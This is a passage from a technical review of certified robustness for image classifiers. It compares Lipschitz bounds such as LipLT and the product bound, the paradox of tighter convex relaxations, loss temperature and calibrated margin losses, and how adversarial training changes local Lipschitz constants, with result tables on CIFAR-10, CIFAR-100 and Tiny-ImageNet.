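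For the two-unit absolute value, GW is 1 − 1 = 0 and ‖G‖·‖W‖ is 2, so LipLT gives the exact constant of 1. In the earlier example, with class A at −1 and 1 and class B at 0, training with the product bound at ε = 0.4 labelled every point A. LipLT halves the required margin, so a boundary at −0.5 and 0.5 satisfies the requirement at all three points and training can separate the classes.

LipLT can overestimate the Lipschitz constant. For the pair of layers that undo each other, it gives a bound of 2.5, while the product bound is 4 and the true constant is 1.

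For a deeper ReLU network without bypasses, LipLT's bound is an average over every way of cutting the chain of weight matrices at some, all or none of its activations. Each way divides the chain into blocks, and the product of the blocks' largest singular values is the number that goes into the average. Cutting at every activation gives the product bound, which is the largest of these numbers. For five pairs of layers, where the two layers in each pair undo each other and ReLUs separate all ten layers, the product bound is 1,024 and LipLT's is about 31.

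Fazlyab and colleagues use a recursion that gives the same result as listing all the selections. The number of singular values it requires grows with the square of the depth, but a graphics processor can compute many of them in parallel, which brings the running time close to that of the product bound.

They also compute a separate constant for each pair of classes, by subtracting one class's row of the last weight matrix from the other's. The subtraction cancels changes that the two logits share, which don't affect the difference between them. LipLT and the pairwise constants both tightened the bound on MNIST. For a network trained with LipLT, the average pairwise bound was 266 with the product rule and 64 with LipLT. LipLT with a single constant for the whole network gave 420, including the √2 factor. At a radius of 1.58, the pairwise product bound certified barely 1% of test images, while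 LipLT certified 63%.

### Did LipLT's bound produce the improvement?

Fazlyab and colleagues' training method, certified radius maximization (CRM), penalizes small certified radii. On CIFAR-10, their ReLU network had higher certified accuracy than GloRo (64.16% vs. 58.4%) but lower clean accuracy (74.82% vs. 77.0%).

The methods behind these figures differ in more than the bound. GloRo's network used MaxMin, and the losses were different. Both networks are called 6C2F, but the CRM paper lists different layers than Huang and colleagues do. CRM improved both figures compared with GloRo's ReLU network, so LipLT may have recovered much of what ReLU loses under the product bound.

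The accuracies under attack are less informative. CRM scored 72.3% and GloRo 69.2%, but the CRM paper's attack took 100 steps of size 0.001. If that size is an ℓ2 length, the attack could move at most 0.1 from its starting point, less than the permitted 0.141.

A better test is the paper's own comparison on CIFAR-10, which keeps the CRM loss and the architecture and changes only the bound.

| Constants used in training | Clean, LipLT | Certified, LipLT | Clean, product | Certified, product |
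|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for each pair of classes | 74.8% | 64.2% | 62.3% | 54.7% |
| One for each class, added for a pair | 64.7% | 56.5% | 58.5% | 50.3% |
| One for the whole network, times √2 | 74.0% | 63.2% | 61.6% | 53.8% |

With pairwise constants, replacing the product rule with LipLT raised clean accuracy by 12.5 points and certified accuracy by 9.5 points. This is the clearest evidence in either paper that a tighter bound helps training.

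The size of the gain is uncertain, however, because each result comes from one random seed and the paper mentions no separate tuning for the product bound. CRM is very sensitive to the weight on its penalty. With LipLT, lowering the weight from 15 to 5 raised clean accuracy to 82.9% but left no certificates, and raising it to 50 lowered clean accuracy to 67.3% and certified accuracy to 59.7%. A weight chosen for the product bound might have narrowed the difference.

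Measurements by Fazlyab and colleagues suggest that the product bound is not simply too high by a fixed factor. If it were, retuning could remove the whole disadvantage. They tracked the product and LipLT bounds while training on CIFAR-10 and found that the gap between them became very small when the loss used the product bound. By LipLT's measure, then, the product bound was no longer requiring a margin several times too large.

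This fits the earlier GloRo results, in which ReLU networks had fairly tight bounds but lower accuracy than MaxMin networks. Training with the product bound seems to tighten the bound by making the network avoid functions such as |x|. Fazlyab and colleagues similarly conclude that the product bound limited what the network could express.

The same finding limits what we can conclude from comparing 266 with 64. Those averages come from a network that was trained with LipLT and so was not trained to keep the product bound small. Someone who compared the two bounds only on a network trained with the product bound would see little difference and might wrongly conclude that LipLT was not worth using in training.

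On Tiny-ImageNet, CRM had lower clean accuracy than GloRo with MaxMin (24.0% versus 35.5%) and lower certified accuracy (18.0% versus 22.4%). These differences are substantial, although the paper describes CRM's result as on par with the state of the art.

A looser bound may be part of the reason. With 200 classes there are 19,900 pairs, so Fazlyab and colleagues used LipLT only up to the last hidden layer and the product rule for the final step. ReLU probably contributed too. But Huang and colleagues also used a form of ReLU with their local bound, and they reached 30.8% clean and 20.7% certified accuracy with the BCP loss, so ReLU can't explain the whole shortfall.

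### The paradox of certified training

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, studied a different family of upper bounds, called convex relaxations. These bound the logits directly, by passing a set of possible values through the network, instead of estimating a Lipschitz constant. The training loss uses the worst logits in the resulting set. The experiments use the ℓ∞ norm.

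Interval bound propagation (IBP), the loosest common relaxation, tracks a lower and an upper limit for each neuron and treats the neurons as independent. If two neurons both equal x, and x lies between −1 and 1, IBP bounds their difference between −2 and 2, although it is always 0. Tighter relaxations express each neuron's limits in terms of earlier neurons, so the two copies of x can cancel.

Jovanović and colleagues trained the same MNIST network with each relaxation at a radius of 0.3. They measured each relaxation's tightness on a separate, conventionally trained network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. A larger area means a tighter relaxation.

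| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The loosest relaxation gave the best result. This is surprising because, with the same weights, a strictly tighter relaxation certifies every input that a looser one does. The tighter relaxation's highest achievable certified accuracy therefore cannot be lower, as Jovanović and colleagues prove. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP, yet training with hBox gave a certified accuracy about three percentage points lower, so gradient descent must have found worse weights.

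They identify two properties of a relaxation that make good weights harder to find. One is discontinuity, where the bound jumps as the weights change smoothly. For example, take ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x between −1 and 1. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with one of two straight lines, and switches lines when w passes zero. Its lower bound on the output is 1 for w just below zero, but only 0.1 for w = 0.1. At w = 0.1, the gradient points towards larger w, even though decreasing w to just below zero would raise the bound to 1.

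The other property is sensitivity. When the first layer's weights shift slightly, IBP's bounds change piecewise linearly, whereas those of CROWN and DeepZ follow ratios of polynomials whose degree can grow exponentially with depth. These functions can have many poor local optima. DeepZ is highly sensitive even though it has no discontinuities.

In another experiment, they deliberately loosened IBP by widening every interval before each ReLU. With a fixed widening of 1 on each side, certified accuracy was 80.0%. They then varied the widening between 0 and 1 in a sawtooth pattern, which makes the bound strictly tighter but adds jumps. Certified accuracy rose to 81.8% with few jumps, but fell to 57.0% with a thousand times as many at about the same tightness, because the harm from the jumps then outweighed the benefit of the tighter bound.

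Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this explanation by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights, which removes jumps and flattens poor local optima. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, a small network trained without smoothing reached 37.7% certified accuracy with IBP and 36.7% with DeepPoly (mathematically the same as CROWN). With smoothing, DeepPoly rose to 39.0% and IBP fell to 34.1%, as we would expect if DeepPoly's tight relaxation had been hard to optimise.

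Smoothing did not remove the paradox everywhere. At a radius of 8/255, DeepPoly with smoothing reached 22.2%, while IBP with ordinary training reached 25.7%. Balauca and colleagues suggest that large radii need the stronger regularisation that a loose bound provides, but acknowledge that other causes may remain.

Their results also show that the paradox depends on the setting. With a larger network at 2/255, DeepPoly trained in the ordinary way reached 53.2% certified accuracy, compared with 45.4% for IBP, and its clean accuracy was more than ten points higher. Still, a loose bound has the practical advantage of needing less compute. IBP could train a network with 17 million parameters, which reached 56.0%, while DeepPoly needed too much compute to use at that size.

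### Does the paradox apply to Lipschitz bounds?

Jovanović and colleagues' experiments do not include Lipschitz bounds, so this section relies on the formulas and the training results above. The theorem also applies to Lipschitz bounds, because its proof requires only that one bound never certifies fewer inputs than the other. With a perfect optimiser, neither LipLT nor the local bound would do worse than the product bound on the training images.

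The two causes of the paradox do not seem to affect LipLT. Its bound is built from sums and products of largest singular values, which change continuously with the weights, so it has no switch like CROWN's. It is also no harder to optimize than the product bound when training changes one layer at a time. In a ReLU network without bypasses, each term LipLT averages contains a given layer exactly once, so the bound is convex in that layer's weights and has no poor local minima. Changing all the layers at once is more complicated for both bounds.

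The local bound has jumps. In the toy network, the second neuron is always off, with an upper limit of −1.8. If training added a bias to that neuron, the local bound would not change until the bias passed 1.8. The method would then have to restore the neuron's rows and columns, and the bound would jump from 1 to about 5.7. hBox jumps in much the same way when a neuron changes from possibly varying to certainly on.

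Even so, training with the local bound gave better results than training with the product bound in all five comparisons. The jumps may have reduced the gains.

In the CRM comparison, adding the Lipschitz constants of two classes gave a tighter bound on average than using one constant for the whole network (18.3 compared with 23.4 on CIFAR-10, both with LipLT). But training with the tighter bound gave lower clean and certified accuracy, whether the constants were computed with LipLT or the product rule. Fazlyab and colleagues do not explain why.

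The averages come from a network trained with pairwise constants, and training with another bound can change which bound is tighter. Suppose the last layer has one row of weights per class, and the rows all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The difference between any two rows then has length √2, or about 1.41. The bound for the whole network is also √2, so it is exact for every pair, but adding the two classes' constants gives 2. That sum would be exact only if the two rows pointed in opposite directions, and with ten classes, not every pair can do so. Training can therefore make the whole-network bound exact for every pair in this layer, but not the sum. If this explains the result, the relevant measure is how tight a bound can become on networks that classify well, and measuring the bound on a network trained with a different one may not reveal this.

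## Is it the constant or the scale of the loss that places the boundary?

A decision boundary can be too smooth because the network's Lipschitz constant was overestimated, which makes training keep the network flatter than the designer intended. It can also be too smooth because the target constant was set too low, even if the estimate was accurate. A tighter bound helps only in the first case. Whether a target is too low depends on the loss, because Lipschitz functions with arbitrarily small constants can produce the same boundaries as those with larger ones.

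### Rescaling the logits

Dividing every logit by a positive number T divides both the logit margin and the Lipschitz constant by T, so neither the certified radius nor the decision boundary changes. *LiST* makes this point about temperature scaling, a common way to correct a trained network's confidence by dividing its logits by a number chosen on held-out data. Temperature scaling can make the predicted probabilities match the network's accuracy more closely, but it can't change the network's robustness.

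The three-class image from earlier has logits of 4.0, 1.5 and 0.5, a constant of 5 and a certified radius of 0.35. Dividing the logits by 5 gives 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. This also reduces the constant to 1, and the radius stays at 0.35. But the probability of the correct class falls from 0.90 to 0.48, and the cross-entropy loss rises from 0.11 to 0.74.

Cross-entropy has a fixed scale, meaning that a given logit margin produces the same loss whatever the network's Lipschitz constant is. An unconstrained network can always adapt to that scale by making its logits larger. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) proves that such a network can bring its training loss to zero only if its Lipschitz constant grows without limit. In the paper's MNIST example, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%.

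Once a network with a fixed Lipschitz constant is as steep as the constraint allows, it can lower the loss on one point only by moving the boundary away from that point, possibly toward another.

### Moving the boundary with an exact constant

The four training points used earlier, three negative ones at 0 and a positive one at 1.6, show how much this matters. Suppose we train a model on them with plain cross-entropy and no margin requirement. Its score is L·(x − b), so its Lipschitz constant is L and its boundary is at b.

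| Constant L | Best boundary b | Distance from the positive point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.61 | 0.01, on the wrong side |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

This table contains no estimation error. With L = 1, the scores at 0 and 1.6 can differ by at most 1.6, which is too little to give both classes a low loss. The three negative points then outweigh the positive one. With a larger constant, every point can have a low loss, and the boundary approaches the midpoint at 0.8.

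Keeping the constant at 1 and multiplying the score by 20 inside the loss would also put the boundary at 0.83. Béthune and colleagues call this multiplier the temperature, τ, and point out that one can equally well tune τ or the constant. Only their product affects the boundary. (Brau and colleagues use the opposite convention, in which the temperature divides the logits, so their high temperature is Béthune's low τ.)

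### What a network with a constant of 1 can represent

Béthune and colleagues argue that limiting a network's Lipschitz constant to 1 makes it less expressive for regression, where the output values matter, but not for classification, although such networks are often described as less expressive without that distinction. They prove that for essentially any binary classifier, the signed distance to its boundary is a function with a constant of 1 and the same boundary. If the two classes are separated by some minimum distance, a network built from MaxMin layers with a constant of 1 can classify them without error.

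They also tested this in practice. One network learned the signed distance to a Koch snowflake subdivided four times, which is a nearly fractal curve. Another, with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, learned the training images of CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes) after the researchers had replaced every label with a random one. It reached 99.9% training accuracy with its Lipschitz constant bounded by 1.002 and τ = 256. Its accuracy on new images was 1%, which is chance, so the experiment is evidence only about capacity.

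The loss still greatly affected the margins in this experiment. With cross-entropy, 38% of the randomly labelled training images had a certificate at a radius of 0.141, compared with 91% for a loss that combined a hinge at that margin and a term rewarding larger margins. Training accuracy was nearly the same for both losses.

Dividing a network by its Lipschitz constant L gives a network with a constant of 1, but nobody knows L exactly. Dividing by the product bound instead keeps the same boundary but may make the true constant far smaller than 1. So even norm-bounded ReLU networks that cannot compute |x| at full slope can produce its boundary. Their shallower slope weakens their certificates and, unless the loss is rescaled, also lowers their accuracy.

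### How temperature sets the trade-off

When τ is very small, the two-class loss is approximately ln 2 minus τ/2 times the signed margin, so training maximises the average margin and can misclassify a point if that increases the other margins by more. Béthune and colleagues give an example with 20 points of one class at 0, 4, 8 and so on, and 20 of the other at 3, 7, 11 and so on. To maximise the average margin, the score must rise by 3 across each wide gap, but it can fall by at most 1 across each narrow gap. It therefore rises overall, and no threshold classifies more than 52.5% of the points correctly. A classifier with a boundary in the middle of every gap would classify all the points correctly, with each point at least 0.5 from a boundary.

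They also varied τ on CIFAR-10, using the same architecture throughout. The radii below are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255.

| τ | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy at 0.141 | Certified at 0.141 | Certified at 0.282 | Certified at 0.424 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8% | 52.5% | 30.8% | 10.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 56.8% | 42.9% | 25.5% | 13.1% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 53.5% | 44.6% | 33.0% | 23.1% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 48.2% | 43.3% | 36.2% | 29.3% |
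| 0.5 | 45.0% | 43.4% | 39.8% | 34.8% | 30.4% |
| 0.25 | 40.6% | 39.5% | 37.0% | 33.5% | 29.7% |

The best τ for certified accuracy is 2 at the smallest radius, 1 at the middle one and 0.5 at the largest. So no single scale is correct, even for one network and one dataset. Some choices are still bad at a given radius. For example, at a radius of 0.141, the default τ = 1 gives lower clean, PGD and certified accuracy than τ = 2.

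The certificates also get looser as τ rises. Certified accuracy is 94% of PGD accuracy at 0.141 when τ = 0.25, but 59% when τ = 8. A likely reason is that a low τ rewards extra margin everywhere, so the score keeps its full slope over long distances. With a high τ, a moderate margin already gives a low loss, so the score can flatten out away from the boundary, which weakens a global certificate.

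Béthune and colleagues partly blame the default τ = 1 for the poor accuracy reported for networks of this type. With tuned loss parameters, a small network with 0.4 million parameters reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### Telling a low target from an overestimate

In the earlier example, the points at −1 and 1 are in class A and the point at 0 is in class B. Suppose training uses plain cross-entropy and caps the product bound at 2. A MaxMin network can reach a true slope of 2, and its loss is lowest with the boundary at −0.26 and 0.26. A network with two ReLU units reaches a slope of only 1, because its product bound is twice its true constant. The score that minimizes its loss is positive everywhere, so it labels every point A.

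Raising the ReLU network's cap to 4 gives it a slope of 2 and exactly the MaxMin network's boundary. But its certificates are half as large, 0.13 instead of 0.26 for the point at 0, because the certifier divides by 4. So when the Lipschitz constant is overestimated by a constant factor, raising the cap can correct the boundary but not the certificates. If the factor depends on the weights, as it does in deep networks, raising the cap may not correct the boundary either.

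So an improvement in clean accuracy after raising the target doesn't show which problem the network had unless one also measures tightness. Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants* for several published networks whose layers have a constant of 1. The largest slope they found was between 74% and 88% of the upper bound, so the bounds were at most about 1.35 times too high. That error is small compared with the factor of 32 by which Béthune's sweep changes the scale. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a bound that is tight after training may still have done harm during training, as with GloRo's ReLU networks.

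### The Calibrated Lipschitz-Margin Loss

Losch and colleagues propose a loss that removes the network's own scale. For a two-class score f(x) and a label y of 1 or −1, let r = y·f(x)/K. This is the certified distance to the boundary, with a negative sign if the prediction is wrong. The Calibrated Lipschitz-Margin Loss (CLL) is

log(1 + exp((ε − r)/σ)),

plus a small penalty λK² that stops the constant from growing without limit. The width σ comes from the radius ε and a number p, called the slack:

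σ = 2ε / [h⁻¹(1 − p) − h⁻¹(p)], where h⁻¹(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)).

This simplifies to σ = ε/ln((1 − p)/p). A point at the required distance ε has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, and a point on the boundary has a loss of −ln p, which is 4.6 for p = 0.01 and 27.6 for p = 10⁻¹². Low slack therefore imposes a large penalty for missing the required margin. With more than two classes, the loss divides the logit difference for each rival class by that pair's own Lipschitz constant.

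Substituting σ into the loss gives log(1 + exp(q·(1 − r/ε))), where q = ln((1 − p)/p). CLL therefore lets the designer set the radius ε separately from how sharply the loss responds when r falls below ε. As with the other margin losses, using an estimate c times the exact constant has the same effect as training at radius cε, so CLL doesn't correct an overestimate.

On the four points with a required radius of 1.0, an ordinary margin loss with a free slope is lowest for a constant score that labels every point negative. CLL depends on f only through f/K, so flattening the score doesn't lower the loss. With an exact Lipschitz constant, its best boundary is at 1.03 for p = 10⁻¹² and at 1.17 for p = 0.01, and both boundaries classify all four points correctly. With p = 0.4, the boundary moves to about 3.6, and the positive point is misclassified again.

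### The two-moons experiment

Losch and colleagues compared CLL with GloRo on two moons, a standard toy dataset of two interleaved half-circles. They set the gap between the classes to exactly 0.3 across 2,000 training points, so a perfect boundary would be at least 0.15 from every point. They used both methods to train seven-layer MaxMin networks, with p = 10⁻¹² for CLL.

At the true margin of 0.3, CLL reached 100% certified accuracy, while GloRo left some points without certificates and produced a smoother boundary. When the requested margin was wider than the gap, CLL's certified accuracy fell slowly, but GloRo's boundary became nearly straight and cut across both moons.

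Scale matters even though GloRo multiplies its margin requirement by K, because training determines the scale. As in the earlier examples, training tends to produce large logits if every point can meet the requirement with room to spare, and a small constant and a smooth function if some points can't. When the target equals the true gap, the closest points have no room to spare, so the second case applies. Losch and colleagues confirmed on CIFAR-10 that multiplying GloRo's logits by a fixed factor inside the loss has almost no effect, because training can compensate.

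The strongest evidence that scale alone can smooth the boundary comes from CLL. At the true margin, with the same architecture and the same kind of bound, p = 0.0001 gave nearly perfect certified accuracy, p = 0.25 gave a boundary much like GloRo's, and p = 0.75 gave a boundary made of a few almost straight pieces.

They also tried skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC), a design whose layers have a Lipschitz constant of 1. None of the nine combinations of depth and margin setting exceeded 90% certified accuracy. The logit difference in these networks had a constant of 2, so it could change by at most 0.6 across the gap of 0.3. This meant that two points facing each other across the gap could not both have a probability above 57% for the correct class. Separating such points reduces plain cross-entropy very little. In the successful CLL network, the corresponding constant, 1/σ, was above 180.

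### Slack and certified accuracy on images

On real images, very low slack does not give the best robustness. Losch and colleagues varied p from 0.01 to 0.8 on CIFAR-10, using 4C3F, a network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers. As p rose, clean accuracy fell from 80% to 68%, while certified accuracy at a radius of 0.141 peaked at 61.9% with p = 0.4.

The printed formula gives a negative σ for p above 0.5, so the sweep can't have used it. Most of the constants in the paper's tables fit the formula with p/2 in place of p, which suggests that the code splits p between the two sides of the boundary. If so, the peak is at 0.2 in the formula. At that value, a training image at twice the required distance still has a loss of 0.22, compared with 0.005 at the lowest slack tested, so training keeps pushing the boundary away from it. That extra distance probably helps on test images,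 where margins tend to be smaller.

The next table compares CLL with the losses that earlier methods used on the same architectures. CPL and SLL are residual designs whose layers have a Lipschitz constant of 1, and LipConv-20 is a 20-layer SOC network.

| Dataset and network | Earlier loss | Clean, earlier → CLL | Certified at 0.141 | Certified at 0.424 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4C3F | GloRo | 77.4% → 77.3% | 59.6% → 61.4% | 24.8% → 29.1% |
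| CIFAR-10, LipConv-20 | SOC | 76.3% → 77.4% | 62.6% → 64.2% | 36.0% → 36.7% |
| CIFAR-10, SLL | AOL | 73.3% → 73.0% | 65.8% → 65.5% | 51.3% → 51.0% |
| CIFAR-100, CPL | CPL | 47.8% → 47.9% | 33.4% → 36.3% | 12.6% → 21.5% |
| CIFAR-100, SLL | AOL | 46.5% → 46.9% | 36.5% → 36.6% | 23.3% → 23.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 8C2F | GloRo | 39.5% → 39.8% | 23.9% → 25.9% | 9.0% → 10.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, LipConv-20 | SOC | 31.7% → 32.6% | 21.0% → 26.0% | 7.5% → 15.5% |

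The CLL figures are averages of nine runs. (For 4C3F, the individual runs average 77.3% clean accuracy, although the paper's main table has 77.6%.)

CLL improved certified accuracy everywhere except on the SLL networks, where the results hardly changed. The earlier SLL networks used the AOL loss, which subtracts an offset from the correct class's score and divides by a temperature. When the constant is fixed at 1, this loss is nearly the same as CLL, so these networks already had a well-chosen scale. The lack of a gain there suggests that much of the gain elsewhere came from the scale.

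The comparisons with GloRo are harder to interpret because the bound also became tighter, from 71% to 80% on 4C3F and from 53% to 64% on 8C2F. The CPL comparison is cleaner because tightness rose only from 74% to 79%, while certified accuracy at the largest radius rose by 8.9 points. However, Losch and colleagues left the last layer unconstrained in their versions of the networks with fixed constants, which they say helped slightly.

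Their title credits "large Lipschitz constants", but the size of K can't be what helps, because rescaling the logits changes nothing. Two of their CIFAR-10 networks had constants of about 709 and 72 but nearly the same certified accuracy (61.3% and 61.4%). The constant after normalisation, 1/σ, was 11.6 for both networks, compared with 7.4 for the GloRo version of 4C3F.

### Choosing the target by calibration

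Someone still has to choose the scale. *LiST*, published in July 2026, proposes using calibration, which means that predictions made with, say, 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Its training method, Lipschitz Scaling Training, holds back a tenth of the training images. After each pass through the rest, it finds the temperature T* that minimises cross-entropy on the held-back images, and then updates the target constant:

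L ← L/T*.

The method lowers the target if the network is overconfident, which puts T* above 1, and raises it if the network is underconfident. When T* settles at 1, the method fixes the target and continues training with all the images. Each of the network's 18 constrained layers receives an equal share of the target, L^(1/18).

On CIFAR-10, four starting values between 0.01 and 10 led to targets near 34.7, all within 3% of each other. The paper proves that a calibrated target exists if the trained network changes continuously with L, but not that there is only one.

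Training a network at L = 1 and finding the factor that best calibrates its logits is a poor way to choose the target constant. That factor was about 1.85, but among networks trained at different fixed constants, the best calibrated had L near 32. Scaling the logits after training doesn't move the boundary, so the L = 1 network stayed at 63% accuracy, too low to justify high confidence. Training at L = 32 produced a different boundary and 87% accuracy, which justifies much larger logits.

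The paper compares its method with networks trained at fixed targets. AutoAttack is a strong combination of several attacks, and calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Target on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Calibration error | AutoAttack accuracy at 0.5 | Certified at 0.141 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 23.0% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 13.5% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
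| L = 16 | 85.5% | 3.2% | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 1.6% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 5.5% | 32.8% | 0.8% |
| LiST, no offset | 86.6% | 0.8% | 43.3% | 34.5% |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 53.0% | 63.1% |

L = 1 is too low here, since L = 4 is better in every column. Above L = 4, clean accuracy and robustness change in opposite directions.

Without an offset in the loss, the calibrated network's clean accuracy is 8 points higher than at L = 4, but its certified accuracy is 28 points lower. The drop in certified accuracy may be larger, because another table in the paper gives 25.8% for CIFAR-10 at the same final target, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. On CIFAR-100, the method settled at L = 25.0, with 57.3% clean and 10.4% certified accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, it settled at L = 14.7, with 42.8% clean and 12.9% certified accuracy. CLL had higher certified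 accuracy on these datasets (36.3% and 25.9%) but lower clean accuracy, though it used different architectures.

### Is calibration a good reason to choose a target?

Calibration picks out a different point on the trade-off between accuracy and robustness for each offset subtracted from the correct class's logit during training, so the designer still has to choose the offset. In *LiST*, an offset of 3 nearly doubled certified accuracy and made calibration only slightly worse. This result makes it hard to accept the paper's description of the calibrated target as a principled equilibrium between accuracy and robustness.

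The calibration criterion also doesn't include the radius, although Béthune's sweep shows that the best scale depends on it. The calibrated target does change with the amount of training data, even when the desired robustness stays the same. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 images instead of 50,000, the target fell from 34.7 to 15.7, and certified accuracy rose from 25.8% to 37.6% while clean accuracy fell by almost ten points.

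The method replaces a search over L with a single long run (about 2,200 passes on CIFAR-10), and the resulting probabilities need no correction. The held-back images can also go back into training, which added at most half a point of clean accuracy.

But calibration and robustness can be handled separately, because temperature scaling leaves every prediction and certificate unchanged. Among targets with acceptable clean accuracy, a designer can choose the one with the best certified accuracy at the radius of interest, then correct the confidence afterwards. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.141, that would favour a target near 4 over one near 35, unless clean accuracy mattered much more than certificates.

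## What does ordinary adversarial training do to the Lipschitz constant and the boundary?

Ordinary adversarial training uses no Lipschitz estimate, but it still discourages steep slopes around the training images, because an attack can easily raise the loss where the network's score drops quickly. The training has this effect only where the attack can reach, so a network can become much flatter around the data and stay steep elsewhere.

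### Flat near the data, steep between the classes

Suppose a negative training point is at 0, a positive one is at 1.6, and an attack can move each by up to ε = 0.5. The loss depends only on the score between −0.5 and 0.5 and between 1.1 and 2.1. If the score is −5 throughout the lower interval and 5 throughout the upper one, it must rise by 10 between 0.5 and 1.1, but how it rises does not affect the loss. An even rise across the whole gap has a slope of about 17, and an even rise within a stretch of 0.01 has a slope of 1,000. In both cases, the local Lipschitz constant within 0.5 of each training point is zero.

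A straight line from −5 at 0 to 5 at 1.6 has a slope of only 6.25. Its margin of 5 is enough for Lipschitz-margin training with the exact constant, which requires 0.5 × 6.25, or about 3.1. The scores with flat stretches also have margins of 5, but they would need at least 8.3. Under adversarial training, however, they have the lower loss, because an attack cannot reduce the margin on the flat stretches, while on the straight line it can cut each point's margin from 5 to about 1.9. The two kinds of training can therefore lead to the same boundary with very different global constants.

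### How much flatter the networks become

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured local steepness in networks trained with and without attacks. For each test image, they searched within the attack radius for the point with the largest ratio of output change to input change. To compute this ratio, they added up the changes in all the outputs and divided by the largest change in any pixel. They used a ten-step search similar to PGD and averaged the largest ratios over the test set.

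Each figure is thus an average of underestimates, and the norms differ from those used for the ℓ2 constants in earlier sections. In the table, gradient regularisation penalises large input gradients instead of training on attacked images, and β is the weight TRADES gives to stable predictions. Restricted ImageNet contains photographs from a subset of ImageNet's classes. The attack radius is 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.005 on Restricted ImageNet.

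| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | Under PGD | Local constant | Restricted ImageNet: clean | Under PGD | Local constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.8% | 0.0% | 425.71 | 93.5% | 7.9% | 32,229 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.7% | 21.3% | 28.53 | 88.5% | 62.1% | 887 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26.23 | 90.3% | 82.3% | 288 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 85.0% | 43.7% | 28.01 | 92.3% | 79.9% | 2,145 |
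| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13.05 | 88.9% | 82.1% | 201 |

Adversarial training reduced the local Lipschitz constant by a factor of 16 on CIFAR-10 and 112 on Restricted ImageNet. TRADES with β = 6 reduced it further on both datasets.

Some of this reduction may come from smaller outputs, which would lower the measure without making the network more robust. Multiplying the CIFAR-10 constants by the radius suggests that an attack can move the outputs by a total of about 13 after standard training and 0.8 after adversarial training. PGD still changed the adversarially trained network's predictions from right to wrong on about 40% of the test images, so the logit margins on those images were probably small too.

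The local Lipschitz constant is also a poor guide to robustness unless one knows the margin. On CIFAR-10, gradient regularisation reduced the constant almost as much as adversarial training did, but the network classified only half as many images correctly under attack. On Restricted ImageNet, the network trained using TRADES with β = 1 had a local constant seven times that of the adversarially trained network, but its accuracy under attack was only 2.4 points lower.

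### Is the loss of accuracy inevitable?

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on both datasets. One possible reason is that images of different classes lie so close together that no classifier can be both accurate and robust. To test this, Yang and colleagues measured the distance from each test image to the nearest training image of a different class. The smallest distance on CIFAR-10 was 0.220 in the ℓ∞ norm, about seven times the attack radius. It was 0.812 on MNIST, where the radius was 0.1, and 0.224 on Restricted ImageNet. SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, had the smallest distance relative to the radius, at 0.110 compared with 0.031.

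Distances between training images were similar, excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images. Robustness at ε requires classes to be more than 2ε apart, and all four datasets met that condition.

They then proved that if all examples of different classes are at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that is robust at r. This classifier scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest example of that class, divided by r, and predicts the class with the lowest score. An example of class y has a score of 0 for y and at least 2 for every other class. Moving the input by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so y still has the lowest score.

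Yang and colleagues state this result for local constants, but each score also has a global constant of at most 1/r, because the distance to a set cannot change faster than the input moves. Like the theorem of Leino and colleagues, this construction gives no reason in principle to prefer local constants.

Earlier researchers constructed a distribution on which every accurate classifier is easy to attack. Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in that example overlap because the features contain unbounded noise, and that the result holds only for attacks larger than those in typical image experiments. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness on image datasets comes from the training methods, which either leave the network too steep or generalise poorly.

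Their measurements support the part about generalisation. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network classified 99.8% of the clean training images correctly and about 93% of the attacked ones. On test images, the figures fell to 83.5% and 43.5%. The network had enough capacity to fit the training data robustly, but much of that robustness did not carry over to new images.

Dropout switches off random units during training. On SVHN, adding it to TRADES with β = 3 raised clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%, and halved the local constant. On CIFAR-10, adding it to adversarial training raised the local constant from 26.23 to 31.59, and accuracy under attack fell slightly. That increase in the constant contradicts the paper's statement that dropout lowered the local constants of all the methods.

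The argument rules out overlapping classes as the explanation for the trade-off on these datasets, but it doesn't show that a network can avoid the trade-off when learning from a limited number of images. The classifier in the proof needs the distance to every possible example of each class. Even when the classes are separated, a test image may be 0.25 from the nearest training image of another class and 0.30 from the nearest one of its own, so a classifier that used only the training images would misclassify it.

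### Layer norms after adversarial training

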